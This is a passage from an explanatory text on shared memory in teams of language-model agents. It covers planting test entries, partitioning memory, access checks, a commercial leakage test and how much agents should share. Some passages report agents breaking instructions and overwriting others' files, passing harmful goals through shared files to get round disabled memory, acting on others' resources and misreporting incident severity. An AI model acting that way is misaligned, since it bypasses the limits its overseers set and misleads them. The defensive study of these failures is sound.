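Before measuring an entry's effect, the team needs to decide what counts as an effect. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates what can be learned from the store's log from what can be learned only from an agent's answer. Exposure means that an agent read from the store while a given false entry could be retrieved, whether or not the search returned it. Access means that the agent received the entry's text. Adoption means that the agent's answer asserts what the entry says.

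An agent can reach one stage without going on to the next. If the network agent searches the store for "packet loss" at 14:15, it is exposed to the note about the database, but the search probably returns something else. The database agent may access the note without adopting it, if it measures the load itself and reports that the load is normal.

*Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) measures how often agents receive information from memory without using it. The study examined 8,000 recorded runs in which agents with a memory system fixed software bugs. Most of the entries the agents received were irrelevant, and the agents didn't use 51 to 80% of the relevant ones, depending on the system.

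Adoption does not always indicate coupling. The repair agent might repeat a note's claim that the database is overloaded because it had already reached that conclusion from the error messages. Xu and colleagues therefore compare each entry with what the agent could already see, and check whether the agent had planned the action before the entry arrived. Coupling can also occur when an agent does not adopt a note's claim. If the database agent measures the load only because of the note, the note has changed its behaviour, even if the agent ends up contradicting the claim.

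An agent's own explanation is weak evidence of how strongly other agents influenced it. Batra and colleagues stopped agents right after they had read the others' responses and made them answer before they could write any reasoning. When Qwen3.5-9B agents went on to change their answer, this early answer already matched their eventual one 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% in the reflection condition. Much of the reasoning that followed may have justified a choice the model had already made.

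### Planting an entry

A more reliable test plants an entry in the store, varies its value, and compares the results with a run in which the entry is hidden. Abrahamsson and colleagues used the same logic when they gave agents private stores. For the note that led to the restart, the procedure could be:

1. Copy the store and the team's data as they stood just before 14:18. Replace the restart tool with a simulated one that records the call and restarts nothing.
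2. Choose what to measure. Here it is the repair agent's answer, from 0 to 100, to how likely it is that the database caused the errors, and whether it calls the restart tool.
3. Write versions of one entry that differ only in a number: "Estimated chance that the database caused the checkout errors: 10%", then 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Keep the author's name the same, because Batra and colleagues found that identical text had a different effect when they attributed it to the reader instead of another agent.
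4. Start the repair agent from the same copy many times with each version, and add the comparison runs in the table.
5. Fit a line to the answers for the five values. Then compare their level, and the rate of restarts, with the other runs.

| Run | What the repair agent can read | What it helps measure |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | The entry, at one of five values | How strongly the answer follows the value |
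| Hidden | Everything except the entry | The effect of having the entry at all |
| Unrelated | An entry of equal length on another subject | The effect of extra text |
| Self-only | Its own earlier estimate but no other agent's | How much it would repeat itself anyway |
| Forced | The entry, pasted straight into the prompt | The effect once a search has returned it |

Suppose the average answers to the five planted values are 42, 48, 54, 60 and 66, which gives a slope of 0.3. If the average in the hidden run is 35, even an entry that gives the database only a 10% chance raises the repair agent's suspicion by 7 points, an effect the slope doesn't measure. This may happen simply because the entry mentions the database.

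The run with a message from an unrelated problem matters because opposite effects can cancel out. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) tested agents that pass each other internal numerical states instead of text. For one small model solving school mathematics problems, messages seemed to make almost no difference, lowering accuracy by only 1 point. But a message from a different problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and using the right problem's message instead regained 5.17 of them, so the content helped enough to offset most of the harm from receiving a message at all.

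The forced run is needed because a note can have no measured effect simply because the search never returned it. Behnam and Wang (2026) point out in *Causal Memory Policy* that an entry's effect equals its chance of being retrieved multiplied by its effect once retrieved. If the search returns the note in 30% of runs and the note then raises the chance of a restart by 50 percentage points, the overall effect is 15 percentage points. If the search never returns it, the measured effect is zero, however persuasive the note is. In their experiments, 52.2% of random changes to the store left the retrieved text unchanged. A note that looks harmless at 14:18 could still cause a restart at 14:35, when the repair agent words its query differently.

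How often agents follow advice should also be measured separately from how much the advice harms their performance. Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, planted plausible but wrong advice in the prompts of agents using websites, and compared each run with one without the advice. The five models followed the advice at the first step in 63 to 72% of cases. On the tasks where they followed it, Qwen3.5-27B's success rate fell from 49.0 to 23.5%, while that of the much weaker Gemma-4-E4B fell only from 23.4 to 21.3%. The more capable agent followed bad advice about as often, but its success rate had further to fall. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, because the researchers selected tasks on which memory had already changed the outcome.

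The main difficulty is the number of runs required. With 20 runs per version, a restart rate near 50% is uncertain by about 22 percentage points either way, and with 100 runs by about 10. Even at 20 runs each, testing five planted values and four comparison versions takes 180 runs for one entry and one reader, so it makes sense to begin with entries that could trigger an expensive action.

Yang's results mean the team should also run the test with all six agents reading and writing as usual. The engineer plants the entry in half of the runs, then counts how many agents adopt it and measures how far apart their estimates end up. The comparison runs must start without the entry, because deleting it halfway through would leave behind any copies that other agents had already reworded.

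An engineer can find which link carries the influence by blocking one link at a time and repeating the run with everything else fixed, as *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does. Li and colleagues instead switched off all reading of the shared memory for teams of six Claude Opus 5 agents. The agents proposed fewer claims (2.2 per run, down from 8.3), but the number of false claims that entered the shared memory hardly changed (28 versus 27 over 60 runs). In those teams, most false claims came from the agents' original sources, and reading the shared memory mainly added repetition.

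The same test can check whether a partition or a write rule works. Once it is in place, the slope for the planted guess should be close to zero. The engineer should then plant a true correction, such as the database agent's finding that the load is normal, and check that the repair agent still adopts it. If neither the guess nor the correction affects the repair agent any longer, the partition or rule has also blocked the information that would have prevented the restart.

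## Dividing memory and tools into separate spaces

The most direct way to weaken the log agent's effect on the repair agent is to partition memory so that the repair agent can't read the guess. Designers have to choose where to divide the memory, have software check every read against those divisions, and divide the tools too.

### Where to draw the lines

AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, a page of security guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, lists five lines along which to divide memory: session, user, tenant, agent and group. A session is one stretch of work, such as one outage. A tenant is one of several organisations that use the same service. Designers can also divide by task. Each line contains a different mistake:

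| Line of division | What it separates in the outage | Mistake it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Session | This outage's notes from last month's | An old diagnosis resurfaces as if it described today's fault |
| Task | Finding the cause from writing to customers | A hasty public explanation becomes evidence for the diagnosis |
| Agent | Each investigator's working notes | A first guess reaches the others before anyone checks it |
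| Team or group | Two groups of investigators | One group's error becomes everybody's opinion |
| User | One customer's records from another's | Personal details appear in the wrong case |
| Tenant | The shop's notes from another company's | One company's information reaches another |

Systems often combine several kinds of division. *NeuSymMS* (2026) describes a memory system with separate scopes for facts about a user, an agent and a workflow. Only facts about the user go into prompts, so an agent doesn't treat details from a résumé it processed as facts about the user.

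Like Abrahamsson and colleagues, AWS recommends separation by default. Each deliberately shared space gets its own name, such as `/team-{teamId}/shared/working-context`, and agents need explicit permission to use it.

To limit coupling, agents whose opinions need to stay independent should be in separate spaces. Suppose the company puts the metrics, log and network agents in a "symptoms" space and the database, release and repair agents in a "changes" space. The log agent's guess no longer reaches the repair agent, which now reads notes from the database and release agents, who can check the database's load and the list of releases. The drawback is that the repair agent also loses the log agent's evidence that connections are running out.

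### Counting the paths

When the six agents share one space, each can write what the other five can read, which gives 6 × 5 = 30 directed pairs of writer and reader. Two spaces of three agents have 3 × 2 = 6 pairs each, or 12 in total. With n agents divided equally among k spaces, the total is n(n/k − 1), so three spaces of two leave 6 pairs and six private spaces leave none.

These counts hold only if nothing else carries information between the two spaces. If a program reads both spaces every five minutes and posts a summary for all six agents, the log agent's guess can reach the repair agent through the summary, possibly reworded and without the log agent's name. The summary then reconnects all 18 pairs that the partition had separated.

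A shared tool can have the same effect, because a restart changes what the metrics and database agents measure, and each then writes about it in its own space. If every agent may restart servers, influence can cross in both directions. If only the repair agent may restart them, influence can cross only from changes to symptoms, which restores 9 pairs. The table assumes that the company has also split the task list and given each agent its own scratch folder and cache.

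| Arrangement | Pairs with a direct or indirect path |
|---|---|
| One space of six | 30 |
| Two spaces of three, nothing in common | 12 |
| Two spaces, only the repair agent can restart servers | 21 |
| Two spaces, every agent can restart servers | 30 |
| Two spaces and a summary of both that everyone reads | 30 |

The number of pairs does not measure the strength of the coupling. A restart carries much less information than a note, so 21 pairs with a restart tool between the spaces may be far safer than 21 pairs with written notes.

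*Entity-Collision* (2026) describes how summarizing stored notes accidentally removed the separation between users. In its example, a user, Alice, stores a private note about meeting Mallory at 3pm, and a language model later condenses stored notes into short facts. The software that saved these facts left the owner's name blank, and the memory system let everyone read entries without an owner. The developers caught the fault before it exposed any outside user and fixed it with one line of code that copies the owner from the original note to the new fact. They found that any step that creates an entry without recording on whose behalf it runs can cause the same leak.

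### Checking every read

An agent may ignore an instruction such as "don't read the other group's notes", so the instruction alone doesn't partition memory. Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that ordinary code outside the model has to enforce such limits. A language model receives its instructions and any retrieved text as one stream, and retrieved text can imitate an instruction. Training may make violations rarer but can't guarantee that none occur. Code can instead compare an agent's identity with an entry's scope, and the persuasiveness of the text doesn't affect the result.

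The comparison can be very simple. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) uses this rule for an entry m and an agent a:

visible(m, a) = true if a owns m or m is marked "shared"; otherwise false

The system treats an entry as private if its sharing label is missing or malformed. A blank label therefore hides the entry, unlike the blank owner field that exposed one in Alice's case. When every entry was private, the researchers found no exposures in 450 trials.

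When the repair agent searches for the cause of the checkout errors at 14:18, a full check could run as follows:

1. The software that runs the agent attaches the agent's identity to the request. The agent can't set or change this identity.
2. The store looks up which spaces that identity may read.
3. The search considers only entries in those spaces.
4. Before the software pastes the results into the prompt, it checks the scope of each one again.
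5. If the agent asked for a forbidden space, the store refuses and logs the attempt.

The filter in step 3 should run before the search ranks its results. If the search first picks the 20 best matches and then drops the forbidden ones, the agent may receive nothing, even though a permitted entry ranked 21st.

Step 4 repeats the check because a program can easily have a path that skips the earlier one. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) reports that AgentMemory failed tests of whether it kept scopes and users separate. According to a later bug report, one of AgentMemory's search functions didn't filter by agent. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with simulated users in which a pooled search returned other users' entries. Splitting the store, filtering by owner, and checking ownership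 of the returned text could each block the leak, so a system that uses two of these has a backup.

A search filter doesn't stop agents from requesting an entry directly by its identifier, which they might find in a log or another note. *memorywire* (2026), which defines a common format for memory operations, treats this as a known class of flaw. Its review screen changes an entry only if both the identifier and the owner match. It returns the same error message whatever the reason for refusal, so someone guessing identifiers can't learn from the error which ones exist.

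### Entries with several sources

A rule based on one owner doesn't settle who may read a note that combines several agents' work. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study from Accenture, describes a system that bases access on everything that went into an entry. The system has a private tier for entries that only the user whose work produced them can use, and a shared tier for knowledge that may help others.

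Permissions form two graphs, which can change over time. One links each user to the agents that the user may call, and the other links each agent to the resources, such as databases and tools, that it may use. When agent a works for user u at time t, it can read these entries:

M(u, a, t) = { m : A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t) }

A(m) is the set of agents that helped produce entry m, and A(u, t) is the set of agents that user u may call. R(m) is the set of resources used to produce m, and R(a, t) is the set of resources that the reading agent a may use. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on its left is also in the set on its right.

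If the log agent writes a note using payment logs that the release agent can't read, the release agent can't read the note either, even in the shared tier. A summary that combines this note with the database agent's measurements has the same restriction, plus any that come with the measurements. Adding sources to a summary can therefore reduce but never increase the number of agents able to read it. If someone withdraws a permission, the entries that depend on it disappear from the next read.

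The rule depends on complete records. If the software fails to record an entry's sources, A(m) and R(m) are empty. Because the empty set is contained in every set, every agent would then pass both conditions, and the leak in Alice's case would recur. The system also uses a language model to remove personal details before writing to the shared tier, but Rezazadeh and colleagues warn that the model may occasionally miss some.

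They tested the design with GPT-4o agents and simulated users. In one experiment, five users asked questions about 609 news articles, and six agents each had access to the articles on one subject. With shared memory, accuracy averaged above 0.90, about the same as with separate memories. When half of the questions overlapped between users, shared memory reduced calls to the article databases by up to 61%.

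In another experiment, five users asked the same 100 science questions in each of nine rounds, while the researchers changed which of five agents each user could call. Accuracy rose from 0.27 to 0.61 as the number of user–agent links rose from 5 to 25, then fell as links were removed. Memory accumulated throughout, but it doesn't seem to explain the rise, because accuracy with 20 links was 0.56 both when links were being added and when they were being removed. The accumulated memory did reduce the number of calls, which fell from 0.57 to 0.21 per question between those two rounds.

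Users reached only the agents and resources that the graphs allowed, which shows that the rule controls access. But the researchers didn't plant false entries, so the results don't show how much the rule reduces coupling.

### A leakage test on a commercial service

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, published in June 2026, tests the partitions in MemClaw, a commercial memory service. Caura.ai, which sells MemClaw, co-wrote the study with researchers at Ben-Gurion University, and the same group built the test software. The evaluation is therefore not independent, although the group published some unflattering results.

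MemClaw's scopes are nested. An entry can be visible to one agent, to that agent's fleet (a group of agents, like a team), or to the whole tenant. The study states the rule for every read as

w ∈ r ⇒ auth(a, s, G)

An agent a may receive a result r containing an entry w only if the policy G allows a to see entries with w's scope s. This rule applies whichever route the agent uses.

Agents also have a trust level from 0 to 3:

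| Trust level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 0 | Reading only |
| 1 | Writing in the agent's own fleet |
| 2 | Reading other fleets' entries |
| 3 | Writing in other fleets |

An agent at level 2 can reconnect two fleets without breaking any rule, because it can read a claim in the other fleet and repeat it in its own. If the outage team were split into two fleets, it would be safer to reserve level 2 for an agent that reports only to the engineer.

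For the leakage test, the researchers set up four fleets of six agents in one tenant. One agent in each fleet stored two secrets, one for the fleet and one for itself. All 24 agents then tried to find all eight secrets, for a total of 192 probes. The rules allowed all six agents in a fleet to read the fleet's secret, but only the agent that stored a private secret to read it. This made 28 probes permitted and 164 forbidden.

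Search returned the secret in 72 of the 164 forbidden probes (44%) and missed it in 4 of the 28 permitted ones (14%). Each probe used the secret's text as the query, so a match was unusually likely. The probes also used a key valid for the whole tenant and filtered by the agent's fleet, so the 44% measures how often the fleet filter failed.

The researchers then used keys tied to individual agents to test fetching by identifier. An agent at trust level 1 fetched an entry from another fleet, which should require level 2. MemClaw had correctly identified the agent, but the code that handled the request checked only the tenant and ignored the agent's fleet and trust level. The company fixed this the next day. In a new test of fetching by identifier, level-1 agents obtained forbidden entries in 0 of 36 attempts, while level-2 agents obtained the entries they were entitled to in all 36. The new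 test did not cover search.

A separate test checked whether new facts reach the right agents. An agent wrote 40 facts for its fleet, then three agents in the same fleet and two outside it searched for each one. Agents in the fleet found the fact in 117 of 120 searches, and agents outside it in 0 of 80. The researchers attribute the three misses to ranking, because similar facts can push the right one out of the results.

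Both tests relied on search, but forbidden entries came back in 44% of cases in one and never in the other. A company that ran only the propagation test would have concluded that the partition worked. The samples were also small, so the true rate could still be as high as about 5% where the result was 0 of 80, and about 10% where it was 0 of 36. All the tests ran in a single tenant, so they don't show whether the service keeps different companies apart.

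The outage team should give each agent its own key, because the store can't reliably enforce limits between the six agents if they all use the company's key. The team should also repeat the forbidden reads through every route the store offers, including fetches by identifier.

### Separate working copies

Agents can get around divided memory by using files. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes agents whose instructions included harmful goals. When researchers switched off the memory interface, some of these agents passed the goals on through shared files.

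Programming teams often give each agent its own working copy of the files and merge the results later. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, compared this with only telling agents not to interfere with one another's work. In their system, a manager agent assigns tasks, each programming agent works and runs tests in its own copy, and finished changes are merged into the main version. The scores below are for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model.

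| Test | One agent | Team with instructions only | Team with separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0-Lite (writing Python libraries) | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |
| PaperBench (reproducing research papers) | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |

The team with separate copies took more than twice as long as one agent on Commit0-Lite and cost about four times as much. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) found that separate copies had no such advantage over instructions. Agents given instructions often broke them and overwrote one another's files, but agents with separate copies couldn't see what the others were doing until the merge, by which time they had often made incompatible decisions. Separate copies prevent silent overwriting, but the evidence that they improve the finished work is mixed.

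Separate spaces also leave some channels open. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that agents with separate code may still use the same databases, network ports and outside services. It suggests separate settings files, scratch databases and port ranges. In the outage, the database agent could run its heavy queries on a replica, a second copy of the database, so they don't slow the network agent's tests.

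Permissions can also carry over between separate spaces. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that Anthropic's programming agent blocks edits to the main copy of a project when it is working in a separate copy. But if a user approves a command in one copy and selects "don't ask again", the approval usually applies in every copy of the project. Approving one agent's request can therefore let another agent run the same command without asking.

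### Separate tools

*A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving parallel agents tool sets that overlap as little as the task allows. If an agent needs a tool outside its set, the software creates another agent with that tool and its own limits, and passes back the result instead of giving the first agent the tool. The log agent, for example, would ask a separate agent to look something up in the release record.

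In the outage, the most important change is to remove the restart tool from the five investigators. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) tested eight models in two simulated workplaces where agents competed and had broader permissions than their tasks required. Some agents acted on resources that belonged to others' tasks. How often this happened depended partly on how the software presented the available actions, not just on permissions.

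Limiting each agent to its own resources doesn't prevent every harm. Agents in Kanchi's simulations could hinder another agent by misreporting the severity of their own incident, which they were allowed to edit. The repair agent's restart at 14:20 was also part of its job, although it hid evidence from the database agent.

Agents with separate tools still have to exchange results. Liu and colleagues recommend passing on a short conclusion with its evidence instead of the agent's full working notes. The bundle should identify the source and its version, point to the relevant passages, and list what remains unchecked. The log agent's note might then become:

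- **Conclusion:** From 14:05 to 14:10, hundreds of requests failed because no database connection was available.
- **Evidence:** Error log, copy saved at 14:10, with links to the matching lines.
- **Not checked:** Whether the database is overloaded, and why the connections ran out.

The repair agent receives the useful finding without the guess. It can open the log lines if it has permission to read them, and the last item points it to the measurement that would have prevented the restart. But the format can't stop an agent from writing a guess as its conclusion.

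### Tool overlap and lost speed

Separate tools may also make a team faster, because agents spend less time waiting for one another. Liu and colleagues express this with Amdahl's law, a formula for how much faster a job gets when N workers share it:

speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/N)

Here f is the fraction of the work that must be done one step at a time. Liu and colleagues suggest that f grows linearly with the overlap between agents' tool sets and with other shared resources, such as processors and locks. Suppose 10% of the outage work is sequential when the six agents have separate tools. The speedup is then 1/(0.10 + 0.90/6) = 4. If sharing tools makes agents queue and raises the sequential share to 25%, the speedup falls to 1/(0.25 + 0.75/6), or about 2.7.

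The percentages in this example are invented, and Liu and colleagues present the link between overlap and f as an untested hypothesis. The closest evidence comes from *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026), in which teams of one to five agents worked on 20 programming subtasks. Teams gained more speed when more of the subtasks were independent, as Amdahl's law predicts, but on the most parallel tasks their speedup fell short of the law's upper limit.

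They also compared teams whose subtasks were divided in advance with teams whose agents chose their own. When subtasks were divided in advance, the median team was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent and had 4 failed tests. When agents chose their own, the median team was 0.88 times as fast as a single agent and had 19 failed tests. These agents sometimes edited the same file at once or replaced a file that another had finished. However, dividing subtasks in advance made agents wait longer for the slowest member of the team.

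This supports dividing the work clearly, but Mieczkowski and colleagues varied how subtasks depended on each other and how agents got their assignments, not how much the agents' tools overlapped. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to give teams the same work and computing power and change only how many tools the agents share.

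## Deciding how much to share, and when

Partitions determine which agents can read an entry, but designers can also choose when it becomes readable. Two agents that work apart for 20 minutes and then exchange notes end up with much the same information as two that share throughout, but they form their first opinions independently. In the outage, a release agent that hasn't read the log agent's guess about the database is more likely to keep studying the 13:50 release. But separated agents repeat one another's work and receive corrections late.

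### Models of research communities

Philosophers and sociologists studied this trade-off in simulated communities long before language-model agents existed. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) models researchers who repeatedly choose between two methods. Method A has a known success rate, and method B is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each researcher uses whichever method looks better, and updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. Only trials of B give new evidence, so if everyone abandons B after some bad luck, the mistake is permanent.

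A small example shows how sharing can cause this. Suppose B succeeds 60% of the time if it is the better method and 40% if it is the worse one. By Bayes's rule, each success multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each failure multiplies them by 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. Six researchers each start with odds of 1.2 to 1 in favour of B, which is in fact better, and try it once. Two trials succeed and four fail.

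- **If they share all results,** everyone's odds become 1.2 × 1.5² × (2/3)⁴ = 0.53, so all six switch to A. The chance of two or fewer successes in six trials is 18%.
- **If they share nothing,** the four who saw a failure have odds of 0.8 and switch to A, while the two who saw a success have odds of 1.8 and continue with B. All six give up at this stage only if every trial fails, which happens 0.4% of the time.

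The drawback of complete isolation is that the four who gave up never hear about later successes. A sparse network, such as a ring in which each researcher hears from two neighbours, is a compromise. Some researchers probably keep testing B, and the others can return to it after seeing their results. Zollman found that in some situations communities are more reliable when their members know less about one another's results, but they take longer to agree.

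Lazer and Friedman found a similar pattern in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), which simulates agents searching for good solutions to a "rugged" problem, where the value of each choice depends on the others. Many solutions to such a problem can't be improved by changing one part but are still far from the best. Each agent copies a neighbour's solution if it is better than its own, and otherwise tries a small change to its own. Networks that spread information quickly did better at first but worse in the long run, because the agents all settled on the same mediocre solution.

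Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor showed in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* that sparse networks in models like Zollman's lose their advantage under many other parameter values. The advantage appears mainly when a few researchers run small trials of methods that are hard to tell apart. In the example above, if each researcher ran 20 trials instead of one, the chance that the pooled results would turn everyone against B would fall from 18% to about 1%. A researcher using only their own 20 trials would still turn against B about 13% of the time. Sharing is therefore most dangerous early, when the evidence is thin, as it was when the log agent wrote its note at 14:10.

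### Experiments with people

In *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012), Mason and Watts tested the claim about rugged problems on people. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 searched for the best spot on a hidden landscape, and each member could see some of the others' results. Contrary to Lazer and Friedman's simulations, groups whose networks spread information quickly did better. The simulated agents followed a fixed rule for copying, but people's decisions to copy or explore depended partly on their network. The simulations are therefore a poor guide to language-model agents unless someone measures how readily those agents copy.

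*How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) reports an experiment in which groups of three people worked on the travelling salesperson problem, where the goal is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. The researchers randomly assigned each group to a condition in which its members saw one another's solutions constantly, intermittently or never.

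| Contact | Average quality of solutions | How often groups found the best route |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | High | Less often |
| Intermittent | High | Often |
| None | Lower | Often |

Groups that shared intermittently improved most in the rounds when they saw one another's solutions after working apart. Bernstein and colleagues also found that letting people save and reload their own best solution, like constant contact, raised average performance but reduced exploration. If agents respond the same way, even a private memory could keep an agent fixed on its first idea.

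### What happens when agents share everything

In *Learning to Share*, Fioresi, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) compared different amounts of sharing among language-model agents. Three teams worked on the same question in parallel, and a language model combined their answers into one. The teams could also use a shared memory that listed a short summary of each saved step, and they could open the full text of any step that looked useful. One version saved every step, while another used a small model trained to decide which steps to save. The table shows results with GPT-5.1 on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and other tools, and AssistantBench, which has 181 web tasks.

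| What the teams shared | GAIA accuracy | GAIA time per task | AssistantBench accuracy | AssistantBench time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 1,005 s | 24.0% | 1,389 s |
| Every step | 44.2% | 967 s | 23.0% | 784 s |
| Steps chosen by the trained model | 49.1% | 792 s | 26.7% | 882 s |

The time savings are large, but the differences in accuracy are small. On GAIA, sharing everything led to about six fewer correct answers out of 165 than sharing nothing, while sharing what the trained model selected led to about two more. The trained model was not very strict, keeping 85% of steps on AssistantBench. An untrained language model that kept only 44% was slightly less accurate, so which steps a filter removes seems to matter more than how many.

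The form of what agents share also affects how similar they become. In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) had agents solve optimization problems whose answers a program could score. When agents read one another's complete solutions, the average distance between their proposals fell from 0.315 to 0.229, and most of the drop came in a single round. Interaction tended to help teams whose members were all copies of one model, but it hurt teams that mixed Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini models, which had begun with more varied ideas. In a debate format, for instance, it raised the average score of same-model teams by 0.012 and lowered that of mixed teams by 0.078, on a scale from 0 to 1.

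Mixed teams avoided this loss when their agents wrote proposals independently and another agent combined them afterwards. However, on five of seven tasks, the combining agent copied the best proposal at least 80% of the time. Merging at the end preserves variety but may do little to join partial discoveries. The tests used models from 2024 and 2025 and few runs, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

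Criticism helped when agents could easily find the fault. On a problem about packing items under a weight limit, mixed teams that debated produced a valid answer in 10 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 for same-model teams. On a problem where the violated rule was hard to find, the mixed teams produced a valid answer in 0 of 10 runs, compared with 6 of 10 for the same-model teams.

### Building on progress that agents can check

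Sharing has produced much larger gains on tasks where agents can test one another's discoveries. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave identical agents the same task and a shared directory. Each agent had to claim a different approach, post its results with evidence, and adopt another agent's approach only if that approach was clearly better. An agent that switched was still supposed to keep some variation of its own.

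The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players must work out for themselves. Teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved 8.0% of games, while the best of five independent agents solved 2.2%. Matching the team would have taken about 33 independent agents. This comparison matters because five attempts are more likely to succeed than one even without communication. If s of n single-agent trials succeed, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen trials is a success is

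best@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. In one game, 6 of 64 single-agent trials succeeded, so the best of three independent agents would solve it 25.9% of the time. Teams of three solved it in 90% of runs. In another game, none of the 64 single agents succeeded, but teams of five did so in 65% of runs.

Most of the gain came from a few of the 25 games, and in seven games the teams made less progress than the best of five independent agents. Teams also used nearly twice as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as the same number of independent agents. When each agent was limited to about 400,000 output tokens or fewer, independent agents did better because the benefits of coordinating had not yet made up for the tokens it used. Newer models solve these games easily, so the gains from sharing may differ for them.

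Park and colleagues suggest that communication helps when agents have enough time to build on discoveries and a reliable way to tell whether those discoveries are improvements. In the games, reaching a new level provides that check. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where partial progress is harder to judge, a communicating pair did no better than two independent attempts. In the outage, agents can also check whether a fix has worked, by watching the error rate for long enough. The restart at 14:20 brought the error rate to zero for ten minutes without fixing the fault, so agents that check too soon can spread a false report of success.

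### When agents need one another's information

In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) varied how much agents could gain from sharing. Each of five agents had to predict the outputs of eight unknown mathematical functions from a limited number of measurements of each. Some functions were the same for all five agents. The agents had a message board, but their instructions did not ask them to use it.

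Only three of 13 models improved substantially with the board. Gemini 4 Argon's average score rose from 0.629 to 0.943 out of 1, while GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gained about 0.11 and 0.10. Of these three, only Sol and Astra were tested on other settings. Their gains were largest when the agents had all eight functions in common and each agent had 8 or 16 measurements per function. With 32 measurements, agents could manage alone and the gains largely disappeared. With four, they needed help more but often exchanged general advice and failed to notice that they were working on the same functions.

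Timing may explain part of Argon's lead. In one illustrative run, Astra agents didn't share results until they had used seven of their eight measurements per function. Argon agents on the same task asked one another to wait, compared early results, and then divided up the remaining measurements. This suggests that the outage team's agents should share their plans before starting resource-intensive checks, even if they keep their diagnoses private.

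Some information is impossible to rediscover. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) presents NP-Bench, a set of coordination tests for programming agents. In one test, a project contained two login modules that looked equally suitable, but the team had approved only one, and nothing in the code showed which. Agents in a new session chose the wrong module every time without the recorded decision and never with it. This held for both a strong and a weak model, in five runs each. Because the test was built so that only memory could supply the answer, it shows that recording a decision can prevent a mistake, but not how often real projects depend on decisions that the code doesn't show.

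Another NP-Bench test suggests that a message's content matters, as well as whether it arrives. One agent renamed a field in a program and changed its units from dollars to cents while another was writing code that used the old field. With Claude Opus 4.8, a vague warning that something might be changing prevented the error in 0 of 15 runs. Telling the second agent the exact change in advance, with a plan to merge the first agent's work before its own, prevented the error in 15 of 15. The plan was both earlier and more specific than the warning, so the test doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of detail.

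A single handover can provide most of the benefit of sharing. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), agents that worked on related code without knowing about each other succeeded in only 38% of cases, even with the correct tests available. Letting one agent finish and hand its work to the next recovered much of the loss and used a similar number of tokens. Giving both agents a second turn used significantly more tokens and brought no discernible improvement.

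A shared record also helps when agents have to adopt common terms. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had one agent describe an object to another using symbols that had no agreed meaning. With 25 possible messages, pairs reached 86.7% accuracy when each agent had a private notebook and 74.7% when each could see only the last 20 rounds. With 27 possible messages, pairs with notebooks did no better than pairs without them (65.3% against 66.0%), but a public table of successful meanings raised accuracy to 82.7%. Each average comes from only three runs. The software built the public table from confirmed successes, so the result supports sharing settled conventions more than sharing guesses.

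### Why more agents don't cancel out a bias

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that interaction can make a larger group of agents less safe than individual agents that sometimes guess wrong. In their simulations, two agents at a time each chose one of two words and gained points if they matched. Each agent remembered its last five encounters, and over time the whole group usually settled on one word. For one pair of words, the table shows how often groups of GPT-4o agents settled on the favoured word, even though single agents had started with almost no preference.

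| Group size | Share of runs ending on the favoured word |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Early chance events can decide which word a small group settles on, but in a large group they average out, and any slight tendency in how agents respond to their memories determines the result. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For one pair of words, single Llama agents preferred one, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other.

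The game had no correct answer and agents gained points only for agreeing, so the percentages don't predict how often an outage team will be wrong. But they do show why agreement in a large connected group is weak evidence. Two separate groups of three would settle on different words about 48% of the time (2 × 0.599 × 0.401), which would alert an engineer that the choice was partly arbitrary. The engineer would get no such warning from one connected group, because it would report a single word.

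### Three schedules for the outage team

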